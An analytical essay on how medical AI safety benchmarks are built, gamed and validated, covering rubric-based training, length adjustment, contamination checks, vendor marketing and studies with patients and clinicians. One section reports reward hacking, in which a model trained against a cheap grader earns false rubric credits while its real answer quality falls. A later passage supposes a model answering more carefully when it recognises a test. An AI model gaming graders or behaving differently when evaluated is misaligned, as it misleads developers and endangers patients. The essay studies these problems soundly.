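In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote each question's rubric from a reference answer, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The model's HealthBench score rose from 8.2% to 31.9%.

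Much of that gain may have little to do with medicine, because the starting model had not yet learned to respond as an assistant. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assistant version of the same model scored 21.4% before any rubric training, although that paper used a different grader and only 1,000 of the conversations.

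Gunjal and colleagues also report better scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. But those scores came from separate models trained on science questions, so they don't show that training on medical rubrics improves results on a different kind of medical test.

The largest gain came from a smaller model, in a study by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *InfiMed-ORBIT*. They started with medical dialogues and searched HealthBench for similar cases. A language model then wrote a new rubric for each dialogue, using those cases' rubrics as examples. They tested the result on HealthBench Hard, whose 1,000 conversations they had kept out of the search.

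| Study | Model | Training questions | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | About 20,000 | HealthBench | 8.2 | 31.9 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12,519 | HealthBench, 1,000 conversations | 21.4 | 31.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2,082 | HealthBench Hard | 7.0 | 27.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | About 28,000 | HealthBench Hard | 7.0 | 37.3 |

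OpenAI's o3 scored 31.6 on HealthBench Hard in 2025, so a model with only 4 billion parameters beat it on difficult health conversations. That is hard to believe if the score measures only medical skill. The breakdown supports this doubt, since the smaller model became more accurate but mostly learned to give more complete answers. With the largest training set, its completeness rose from 0.8 to 48.9 and its accuracy from 24.1 to 38.1, while its communication quality fell from 57.5 to 42.1.

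In a further experiment, which used a different grader, the untrained model scored 7.2 on HealthBench Hard. Training on rubrics written with HealthBench examples raised the score to 17.9, while training on rubrics written without them raised it to 10.7, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on the examples. The examples may have helped by making the training rubrics resemble the test's. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to quality, because the rubrics written without examples were more repetitive and less specific to each case. Both explanations could be partly right, and a medical test with unrelated criteria would help to separate them.

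Gunjal and colleagues got a different result when they trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. Training on the physicians' own criteria gave a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for criteria that a language model wrote from reference answers and 31.7% for rating each answer against the reference without criteria. The physicians' criteria therefore gave no advantage over the model-written ones. But every version was trained on HealthBench conversations, the same kind used in the test.

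Researchers now commonly train models on HealthBench. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and testing on the remaining 1,000. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but the scores aren't comparable with those of models that never trained on HealthBench.

The Chinese company Baichuan built its medical model this way. Medical experts chose criteria and weighted them from −10 to 10, and language models expanded these into a larger set (*Baichuan-M2*, 2025). Baichuan then trained a rubric generator that writes new criteria while the medical model talks to simulated patients. The finished model scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, behind only GPT-5 at 46.2. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that its successor scored 44.4, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 42.0.

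Some evidence suggests that Baichuan's gains carry over to other tests. The next model in the series, Baichuan-M4, had the best combined result on the open-ended parts of Med Evidence Bench, which a different team wrote. That test also uses rubrics, though, so the result could also mean that the model has learned to write for rubrics in general.

### When a model exploits the rubric

Reward hacking means raising the training score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI looked for it by training the same model with two graders, the cheap GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met.

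During the medical training, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. A third of the false credits went to answers that met only some parts of a criterion. For example, a grader might give full credit for "call a poison centre now, even if she seems well" to an answer that only mentions a poison centre. In other cases the grader assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted any remark on the right topic.

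The cheap grader's scores rose throughout training, but the model's HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. A developer who watched only the cheap grader's scores would have kept training after the model had started to get worse.

Checking a grader against physicians beforehand would have given little warning that a model could exploit it. On a 100-point measure of agreement with medical experts, the cheap grader scored 76.3 and the stronger one 80.2. But the cheap grader gave about seven times as many false credits during training, because the model had thousands of chances to find the grader's weak spots.

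The researchers found a warning sign that is cheaper to check than scores from a panel of three frontier models. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

Better grading didn't solve the other problem, that a rubric can leave out things that matter. The three frontier models preferred the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of questions when they applied the rubric, but they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

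| Quality | Study's own questions, before and after training | HealthBench questions, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The model's HealthBench score rose by about ten points, but the judges saw almost no change in safety on HealthBench questions. This is the study's most troubling result for anyone who treats HealthBench as a test of harm.

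The likely cause is that the training rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%, which may be why quality fell less on its questions.

This evidence also has weaknesses. The judges were language models instructed to count false claims and mark down long lists containing errors, which may have biased them against the trained model. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training configuration only once. A 7-billion-parameter model will probably make more mistakes when it writes more, whereas a frontier model might have more correct information to add.

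### Adjusting scores for length

Longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. Baichuan found that its model tended to "cover everything" during rubric training, so it added a small bonus for shorter answers that already scored well. Testers can instead adjust scores for length afterwards, as OpenAI does in its safety documents.

OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness and measured how much their scores rose with answer length. An answer of 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, keeps its raw score. For every 500 characters above that, the model loses 2.99 points on the full HealthBench, 3.92 on Hard, 1.47 on Professional and 0.20 on Consensus. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate. On Hard, for example, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw score of 27.1, and its answers averaged 1,450 characters. Being 550 characters below 2,000 gained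 it 550/500 × 3.92, or 4.3 points, for an adjusted score of 31.4.

| Model | Full HealthBench, raw | Adjusted | Average characters | Professional, raw | Adjusted | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 47.9 | 49.6 | 1,724 | 33.8 | 32.9 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 51.4 | 1,922 | 40.7 | 38.4 | 2,775 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 50.7 | 53.3 | 1,567 | 46.8 | 44.1 | 2,920 |
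| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 52.1 | 55.0 | 1,514 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 2,894 |

On the full test, Sol leads GPT-5.5 Instant by 3.6 points when scores are adjusted for length. The raw lead is 1.2 points, which is about the smallest gap that chance is unlikely to produce. OpenAI also writes that Luna improved on GPT-5.5 Instant on every version of HealthBench, but that is true only after the adjustment, since Luna's raw score on the full test is 0.2 points lower. On Professional, Sol leads by about 16 points with or without the adjustment.

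These models don't fit the pattern Mahmoud and colleagues found. Sol wrote shorter answers than GPT-5.5 Instant on three of the four versions, still scored higher, and made about 60% fewer factual errors on OpenAI's separate tests of accuracy. Although OpenAI ran and graded all of these tests itself, shorter answers with fewer errors suggest real improvement.

In the Scale AI experiment, the trained model's answers to HealthBench questions grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Adjusting for length at 2.99 points per 500 characters would remove about 8 of the roughly 10 points gained, leaving less than 2. OpenAI measured that rate on its own models, so it may not apply to a small Qwen model, but most of the gain could plausibly come from length.

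The length penalty treats all extra text alike, whether it is padding or a warning that could save a life. It also doesn't lower the score of a short answer that gains rubric points at the expense of accuracy. Length seems to matter less for NOHARM's ranking, since Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.99 between the order of the models with and without their own length penalty.

### What developers say about their training

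OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that it uses HealthBench and HealthBench Professional to measure progress. Its network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 example answers, and their feedback becomes rubrics that help researchers measure quality. OpenAI also says the feedback informs how ChatGPT responds, but doesn't say whether the rubrics serve as a training reward.

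Using a test to choose which version of a model to release can inflate the model's score, even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer compares ten equally good versions on HealthBench Professional and releases the one with the highest score. The standard error on 525 conversations is about 1.4 points, so luck could put the winner up to about 2 points above its true level. That is small compared with the gains from rubric training, but about as large as some gaps between leading models.

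OpenAI also offers evidence that doesn't depend on HealthBench scores. It gave physicians unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, to write answers to health conversations, and a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. The company reports that the share of health answers with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months of real use. Both results suggest the model has become better at answering health questions, although physicians, too, may favour long answers, and OpenAI doesn't give the lengths of the answers the panel rated.

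Doximity, which makes one of the four clinical tools in the NOHARM study, is more explicit. Mullie (2026) writes in *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions* that physician-written rubrics are part of a single process that "grades releases, defines training rewards, and monitors production". The company treats omissions as a safety failure in both training and testing, and cites the first NOHARM paper as a reason. So before the July results came out, at least one company was training its product to avoid the kind of error NOHARM counts.

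If omissions hurt patients, a company should train its product to make fewer of them, and encouraging this is one of the best uses of a safety test. But training for this makes Doximity's NOHARM score less informative about other dangers, and the company's internal scores are weak evidence if the same rubrics also guided the training.

### NOHARM's contamination test

Private cases can help show whether a model has memorised the public ones, though they don't stop leading models' scores from converging. In June 2026, Wu and colleagues released 30% of the NOHARM cases and kept 70% private. To see what memorisation would look like, they then set up two models to cheat. They pasted the public cases and expert recommendations into Gemini 3.5 Flash's prompt, and they trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, on 330 public examples.

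Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and much lower on the private ones. None of the models in the study showed this pattern, which is good evidence that none had memorised the public cases wholesale.

Milder cheating would be harder to spot. Suppose a model averages 70% and has memorised five of the 30 public cases, on which it now scores 100%. Its average on the public cases rises by 5 points. If scores typically vary by 25 points from case to case, the gap between the public and private averages has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so nobody would notice the rise. The model's score on the whole test would also rise by only 1.5 points.

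The comparison would also fail if a system had stored the private cases during earlier testing, because it would then do equally well on both sets. Preventing this depends on developers honouring the request to retain no data.

Comparing scores on public and private cases can't detect training on the rubric's style, because a model that has learned to spell out every test and follow-up visit will do so on both. Style clearly affects the score, since just asking general models for complete recommendations raised their results on NOHARM. To find out whether a higher score reflects better judgment, researchers would need another check, such as having physicians compare the advice without seeing the rubric.

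A model could also recognise that a prompt comes from a medical test and answer more carefully than it would for a real patient. Public and private cases share the same format, so comparing them wouldn't reveal this either. Researchers could check directly by giving a model the same medical question in a test's standard format and in an ordinary-looking chat, then having physicians grade both answers without knowing which format each came from.

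OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm, but the company saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users. We would expect the opposite from a model that behaves better when tested. The difference might be explained by the simulated users being deliberately adversarial.

### How rankings become advertising

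Companies have a reason to train for these tests, because a good ranking helps sell the product. The NOHARM study found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools, yet three of their makers have used it to claim some kind of win.

AMBOSS announced in July that it "ranks #1 again", and it also advertises the ranking on its home page. Its tool had the highest main score and the lowest severe-error rate, but the announcement leaves out that the tool's lead over the other clinical tools could be due to chance.

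Doximity's claim is narrower than it first appears. The company says in its press release that Doximity Ask ranked first on the study's "real-world clinical sample", which appears to be the small set of tasks that researchers typed in by hand. Its chief executive, Jeff Tangney, later called Doximity Ask "the top-performing U.S.-based model", which excludes the Berlin-based AMBOSS.

OpenEvidence based its headline on another part of the same research, in which physicians could use any resource they liked. It announced that they had chosen its product more often than all other AI chatbots combined. This measures popularity, and doctors may choose a tool because it is fast, free or familiar.

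When a study reports several measures, different products can come first on different measures even if they are all equally good. If four identical tools were compared on three independent measures, there would be a 94% chance that at least two of them came first on at least one. The chance is lower for NOHARM because its measures overlap, but a hospital should still ask any company that claims first place which measure it used and whether its lead was statistically significant.

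## Whether safer scores mean safer care

A model that ranks first on a safety test may not make patients safer, though a company that advertises the ranking implies that it will. The model's advice can help only if someone asks the right question, understands the answer and acts on it, and many patients recover whatever the advice. Studies in which people use the models show how much of a model's advantage remains after these steps.

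### Members of the public using chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised, preregistered study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

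The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best course of action, working alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
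| Named a relevant condition, working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to participants | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models did alone. No group using a model named a relevant condition in more than about 34.5% of cases or chose the best course of action in more than about 44.2%. The control group chose the best course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

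The differences between the models also mostly disappeared when people used them. When the models worked alone, GPT-4o chose the best course of action 16 points more often than Llama 3. The study's test statistics imply that each group of users was within about 2 points of the control group, and that no two of these groups were more than about 3 points apart. A health service that picked GPT-4o for its 16-point lead would have seen little of that difference in patients' decisions.

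Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those participants added any later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other, who also said the pain had come on suddenly, to get emergency care.

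Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. They also had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time, and ten simulated patients with the same model and scenario were usually all right or all wrong. Where simulated patients did 10 points better on the course of action, real participants did only 2 to 3 points better. How well simulated patients named conditions was unrelated to how well real participants did.

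That result is a reason for caution about mental-health tests such as K-Bench and VERA-MH, in which a language model also plays the patient. But it applies only partly, because these tests grade the chatbot's replies rather than the patient's decisions.

The study compared scenarios, so it shows that these tests poorly predicted which situations would go badly. It included only three models, too few to show whether a test can predict which model is safest. It is also limited because MedQA doesn't test for harm, the models date from 2024, and the participants weren't ill. A newer model might ask for missing details more often, but someone would have to repeat the study to find out whether that helps.

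### Physicians with an AI assistant

Doctors should be better than the public at telling a model what matters. Wu and colleagues tested this on NOHARM's cases with 101 generalist physicians in the US. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, which gave 606 answers, split equally between three arms:

- **Conventional resources:** internet search and medical reference works, but no AI
- **AI-assisted:** a chat window with GPT-5.4
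- **Any resource:** anything the physician liked, including AI products

NOHARM's automated grader scored the plans against the same rubrics it uses for models. Physicians scored modestly higher in both arms that allowed AI, but still below many AI systems working alone.

The chat transcripts help explain why. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician then left out. If the physicians had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4, so they must have thought of things that it missed. When they used the chat, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more didn't score higher.

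Some physicians never opened the AI they were offered, so there are two ways to measure its effect. One compares answers by assigned study arm, and the other compares answers written with and without AI.

Comparing answers by whether physicians actually used the AI can make a useless AI look helpful. Suppose a trial has two arms with 100 answers each, and only physicians in one arm can use the AI. In each arm, unhurried physicians write half the answers and average 70 points, while rushed physicians write the other half and average 50. Both arms average 60, so comparing the arms correctly shows no effect. But if the unhurried physicians in the AI arm use it for 40 of their 50 answers and the rushed ones for 10 of theirs, the answers written with AI average 66 points. The 150 answers written without it, across both arms, average 58, so the AI seems to add 8 points.

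Comparing by assigned arm has a different drawback, which is that it understates the effect of using the AI when some people don't use it. If an AI adds 10 points for those who use it and only half do, the arms differ by 5 points. That difference is the effect of offering the AI, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to offer it.

In the NOHARM trial, the gap was larger when the comparison was based on whether physicians actually used the AI than when it was based on the assigned arm. Wu and colleagues call the analysis based on use "exploratory and non-causal". They adjusted for differences between physicians and between cases, but physicians may still open the AI only when they have time to write a fuller answer.

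The trial measured rubric scores, not patients' health. A physician could gain points by copying GPT-5.4's follow-up advice into the plan, whether or not a patient would benefit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which physicians may not see as part of their answer. Some of the gap between physicians and models may therefore reflect how much each writes down. Physicians in the AI-assisted arm used only one model, so the trial didn't test whether a higher-ranked model would have helped them more.

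### An AI safety net in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested an AI tool called AI Consult on real patients. The tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access to the tool. Independent physicians looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions the study reports for its main period.

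| Type of error | Visits with an error, no AI | Visits with an error, AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

These are large improvements for a tool that only comments on notes, but the physicians judged only the notes. Clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, so some of the reduction may come from better records rather than better care. Physicians' agreement on whether a visit contained an error was low, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29.

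Automated grading showed larger reductions in treatment errors, 21.5% with GPT-4.1 as the grader and 19.1% with o3. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had also checked the notes during the visit. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that such a model rates highly, much as a model trained on rubrics learns to write answers that score well.

The benefit also seemed to depend on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, while Penda was still adjusting the tool and making it faster, treatment errors fell by 4.3%. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and the reduction in the following weeks was 12.7%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a ranking of models couldn't have predicted it, because the model was the same throughout.

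Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients. Patients may also be poor judges of their care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

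The physicians found treatment errors in at least half the visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered a phone call a week later said they felt better. Most of these errors either did no harm or did harm that the call wouldn't detect. A test based on expert judgments of potential harm could likewise count errors that lead to no detectable harm.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two patients died after visits in which the tool had raised red alerts. In one case the clinician was in the group without access to the tool, and in the other the alerts weren't reliably visible at the time. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

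A later randomised trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), examined patients' health directly. In the trial, 103 clinicians treated 9,691 patients with or without the tool. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

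Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group.

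The panel did find that the notes had improved, with clinicians who had AI showing 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. The tool therefore improved the scores experts gave, but the trial detected no improvement in patients' health. The tool may still have helped patients. The best estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall of 10 per 1,000, from 2% to 1%.

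The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and 4% unsafe to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and didn't follow it at all in 23%, and even a safer model can't improve care when clinicians don't follow its advice.

### Tests of ChatGPT Health

When patients use a chatbot directly, no clinician is there to catch its mistakes. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that ChatGPT Health had underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department immediately.

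The researchers wrote 60 cases and tested each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. The 52% is 33 errors in 64 answers, which covered only four cases, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the errors. In an extra set of 128 answers about strokes and other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency. The 52% is therefore good evidence of a problem with certain emergencies but a poor estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general.

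The crisis banner, which links users to a suicide helpline, also appeared inconsistently. In the case of a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions that described only the symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added normal test results.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned the test's format, which required models to choose one of four letters and banned follow-up questions. On the researchers' own asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in at most 6 of 25 attempts when they had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when they answered in their own words.

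The opposite happened when they gave six models the original four emergencies. The models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in their own words. All the errors in those answers were recommendations to see someone the same day. The graders had to place these on a scale that offered only "within 24 to 48 hours" or "emergency department now".

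Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the format can change the result greatly in either direction, but they didn't test ChatGPT Health and used only one of the 16 versions of each case. ChatGPT Health had been right on those versions in three of the four emergencies, but in one of those three it had been wrong on the other 15 versions. The original finding about asthma therefore still needs an explanation.

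Newer models also differ on tests of this kind. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4.7% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. A patient might reasonably prefer ChatGPT-5.5 because of these figures, but they don't measure what happened to anyone who followed the answers.

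### What each design can show

| Design | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a product with written cases | ChatGPT Health | Which situations produce dangerous advice | Whether real users describe their symptoms as clearly, or follow the advice |
| Experiment with imagined illness | Bean and colleagues | Whether a model improves people's decisions | How people behave when they are ill |
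| Trial with written cases and doctors | Wu and colleagues | Whether access to AI improves doctors' plans | Whether the better plans help patients |
| Expert review of real visits | Korom and colleagues | Whether clinicians make fewer apparent errors | Whether those errors would have caused harm |
| Randomised trial with patients | Agweyu and colleagues | Whether a tool changes patients' health | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |
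| Safety reports | Penda's 12 reports | How a particular failure happened | How often such failures happen |

None of these studies compared two models' safety scores with how often patients who used those models came to harm. Bean and colleagues came closest, because they tested three models with people using them, but nobody in their study was ill. Both Penda studies used GPT-4o throughout, so they did not compare models.

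### How to test whether a ranking predicts harm

The obvious way to test whether safer scores mean safer care would be to randomly assign clinicians to a high-scoring or a low-scoring model and count how many patients were harmed. The study would have to be very large, because a big difference in test scores can lead to only a tiny difference in how often patients are harmed.

Suppose clinicians using each of two models see 100,000 patients, and one patient in ten raises a question as hard as those in NOHARM. The better model makes severe errors on 9% of these questions and the worse one on 25%, or 900 and 2,500 errors. If clinicians act on half of the errors, and one in ten of those puts a patient in hospital, the models cause 45 and 125 admissions. The models differ by 16 percentage points in severe errors per hard question, but by only 0.08 percentage points in admissions per patient.

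Some patients would also go to hospital or die for other reasons. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, about 0.33% of patients did so within two weeks, which would add 330 cases to each group. The totals would be 375 and 455, and a study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more patients if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues likewise report that detecting modest differences in rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

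Researchers could make the study much smaller by including only patients whose doctors have a question hard enough to send to a specialist. On the same assumptions, one model would then harm 0.45% of patients and the other 1.25%, and the study would need about 2,100 patients per model. If 1% of these sicker patients went to hospital for other reasons, it would need about 4,400 per model.

Such a study could work as follows:

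1. Researchers score at least four models on the safety test, using the same versions and instructions that clinicians will use, and publish the ranking in advance. With two models, the predicted order would be right by luck half the time. With four, only one of the 24 possible orders matches the prediction.
2. The models first run silently on the same visits, as AI Consult did for Penda's control group. Researchers check which models would have warned about the patients who later came to harm, and how many false alarms each would have raised. This affects nobody's care, but it can't show whether clinicians would have acted on the warnings.
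3. Researchers randomly assign clinicians to the models without telling them which one they have. Every model should first meet a minimum standard of safety.
4. A panel that doesn't know which model each clinician used judges the outcomes from hospital records, since most of Penda's patients didn't answer follow-up calls.

Confirming the full ranking of four models would take more patients per model than comparing the best with the worst, because models next to each other in the ranking would differ less. Developers might also replace all four before the results came out. The results would still be useful for judging later models, as long as developers hadn't since trained their models specifically to score well on the test.
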